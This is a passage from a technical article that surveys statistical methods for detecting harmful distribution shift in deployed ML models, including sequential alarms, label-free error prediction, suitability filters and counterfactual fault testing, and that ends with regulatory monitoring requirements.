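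In a test on corrupted handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that only one corruption, moving the digits within the image, consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm. This corruption arguably looks the mildest to a person, so ranking the corruptions by how bad they look would have given the wrong order.

The average error since deployment responds slowly if the model worked well for a long time. Suppose the error was 10% on the first 10,000 inputs and then jumps to 30%. The average passes 17.5% only after another 6,000 inputs, and the lower bound passes it later still. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. False alarms then become possible over a long enough period, but the average time until one is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. For δ = 0.1%, this is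 at least 1,000 steps. In a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the average delay before a correct alarm is shorter when the rise in error is larger.

Labels can arrive late and in batches, which delays the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to the same problem, again with a fixed limit on the chance of a false alarm. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses no labels, but assumes that only the class frequencies change. A hospital might want to know about such a change regardless of its effect on the model's accuracy, since it may indicate an outbreak.

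### Predicted errors in place of labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts how large the deployed model's error is on each input. The second model only needs to separate large errors from small ones, whereas averaging its predictions would require it to be accurate on the target. On labeled data, they choose one threshold that defines a large error and another above which a predicted error is flagged, so that few flags are false. They then track the share of flagged inputs after deployment.

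Suppose the model makes 120 large errors per 1,000 source inputs, and the monitor flags 100 of the 1,000 inputs, 85 of them large errors and 15 false flags. After deployment, it flags 160 per 1,000. If false flags have not become more common, at most 15 of these are false, so at least 145 are large errors. Ignoring any allowance for chance, the monitor raises an alarm because 145 exceeds the original 120.

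If it flags only 110, the same reasoning gives 95 large errors, fewer than 120. Amoukou and colleagues therefore prefer a more sensitive rule that compares the 95 with the 85 flagged errors on the source. But this rule can raise an alarm when the total number of large errors has not changed, because unflagged errors might have fallen from 35 to 25.

Both rules control false alarms only if false flags do not become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may not hold exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests. It would fail if the data shifted toward inputs that look difficult but that the model classifies correctly. The monitor would miss a change in the labeling rule, because the predicted errors depend only on the inputs.

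On four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, the more sensitive rule detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The second models explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the true errors, which supports the claim that they don't need to be very accurate.

The natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained an income classifier on 2014 census records from each American state, then applied it to other states and years. Their rule detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 inputs after the change, and only 2% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. An alarm from the rule was therefore good evidence of harm, but the rule missed too many harmful shifts for a lack of alarms to be strong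 evidence of safety. The test counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

### Suitability filters

An alarm test assumes the model is safe until the data show otherwise, so a very small batch will usually raise no alarm. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. It returns "suitable" only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

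The filter computes 12 signals for each input, such as the model's confidence and the difference between its two highest logits. A logistic regression fitted on labeled source data converts these signals into a probability that the model's prediction is right. The filter averages these probabilities to estimate accuracy on the source test data and on the user's data, then compares the two estimates.

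Suppose the estimates are 90% and 88%, the margin is 5 points, and the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points. The largest plausible fall is 2 + 1.64 × 1.5, or about 4.5 points, which is within the margin, so the filter returns "suitable". If fewer inputs raise the standard error to 2.5 points, the largest plausible fall is 6.1 points, which exceeds the margin, and the result is "inconclusive".

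Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on FMoW satellite images with a margin of zero. It never returned "suitable" when accuracy was more than 3 points below source accuracy, and it returned "suitable" over 80% of the time when accuracy was more than 3 points above. They report nearly 29,000 experiments, but these reuse 46 batches of user data and three networks in different combinations, so they provide much less evidence than 29,000 independent experiments would.

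The limit on wrongly returning "suitable" holds only if the probabilities are right on average for the user's data as well as the source. Pouget and colleagues suggest checking this occasionally with a small labeled sample and adjusting the margin:

new margin = old margin + overestimate on source − overestimate on user data.

If the filter overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the source and 4 points on the user's data, the correction is 3 points and reduces a margin of 5 points to 2. But with 100 labels, the overestimate on the user's data has a standard error of about 3 points, as large as the correction. The experiments did not use this correction.

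The filter addresses covariate shift, not label shift. It also assumes that users provide representative data, so someone who wanted a favorable result could submit only easy inputs. Repeated checks need either a sequential design or a correction for multiple tests, as alarms do.

### Changes in the population and faults in the data

The same alarm can have causes that need different fixes. If the music service's listening records suddenly show less activity, its users may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or a step that matches users to their listening history may have failed and filled in zeros. The first problem may call for retraining the model, and the second for repairing the data pipeline. The model's accuracy can also differ between the two cases, even when the recorded inputs are the same.

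*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* shows how much it matters whether a shift is real or caused by missing data. In a simulation where users listened less, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score to within 1 point on average. In a simulation where failed matches left active users with missing records, it treated those users as inactive and was off by 16 points, worse than the 9 points from assuming no change.

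The proposed method uses records kept by the pipeline itself, such as whether each match succeeded and how old each stored value is:

1. Identify the faults and reproduce them at the same rate in labeled source data.
2. Reweight the source data to match the current population, using only information that the faults did not affect.
3. Run the model on the altered data and compute its accuracy from the known labels.
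4. Undo one fault and repeat. The change in accuracy estimates the benefit of repairing it.

The experiments used several datasets with both natural shifts and deliberately introduced missing values. The table gives the average errors of the accuracy estimates, in points. Its first row covers 12 tasks from the TableShift collection.

| Data | Accuracy unchanged | Importance weighting | Faults and population |
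|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Music subscribers | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

These results assume that someone has correctly identified every fault. When the experimenters introduced four faults at once and left some unidentified, the estimates became less accurate.

In a 12-week simulation on the music data, the most visible fault was sometimes less harmful than another. In week 6, many user profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have helped little, while correcting a wrongly translated payment code would have helped most. In week 12, updating old listening records would have lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The injected faults did not cause this fall, and reweighting the population did not reproduce it.

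### Monitoring in practice and in law

Engineers commonly monitor deployed models with dashboards that track input changes and data faults, although *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* cites evidence that these are only weakly related to drops in performance. The monitors described here could improve on these dashboards, but their published tests used recorded or simulated data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals log D3M's alarms for periodic review by the staff who oversee their models, which would be a cautious way to start.

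Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on the systems' performance after release, throughout their lifetime. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar requirement. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, including how to detect a decline.

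Neither European law prescribes a statistical method, so estimates without labels could contribute to the required evidence. These estimates are unlikely to be enough on their own, because they can miss the failures that monitoring is meant to find. Flühmann and colleagues propose their estimators for monitoring medical AI after release, but their estimates became unreliable when disease prevalence changed. They therefore recommend also using methods that detect and identify shifts. A provider would also need to label some randomly chosen cases to notice a change in what counts as a correct diagnosis.
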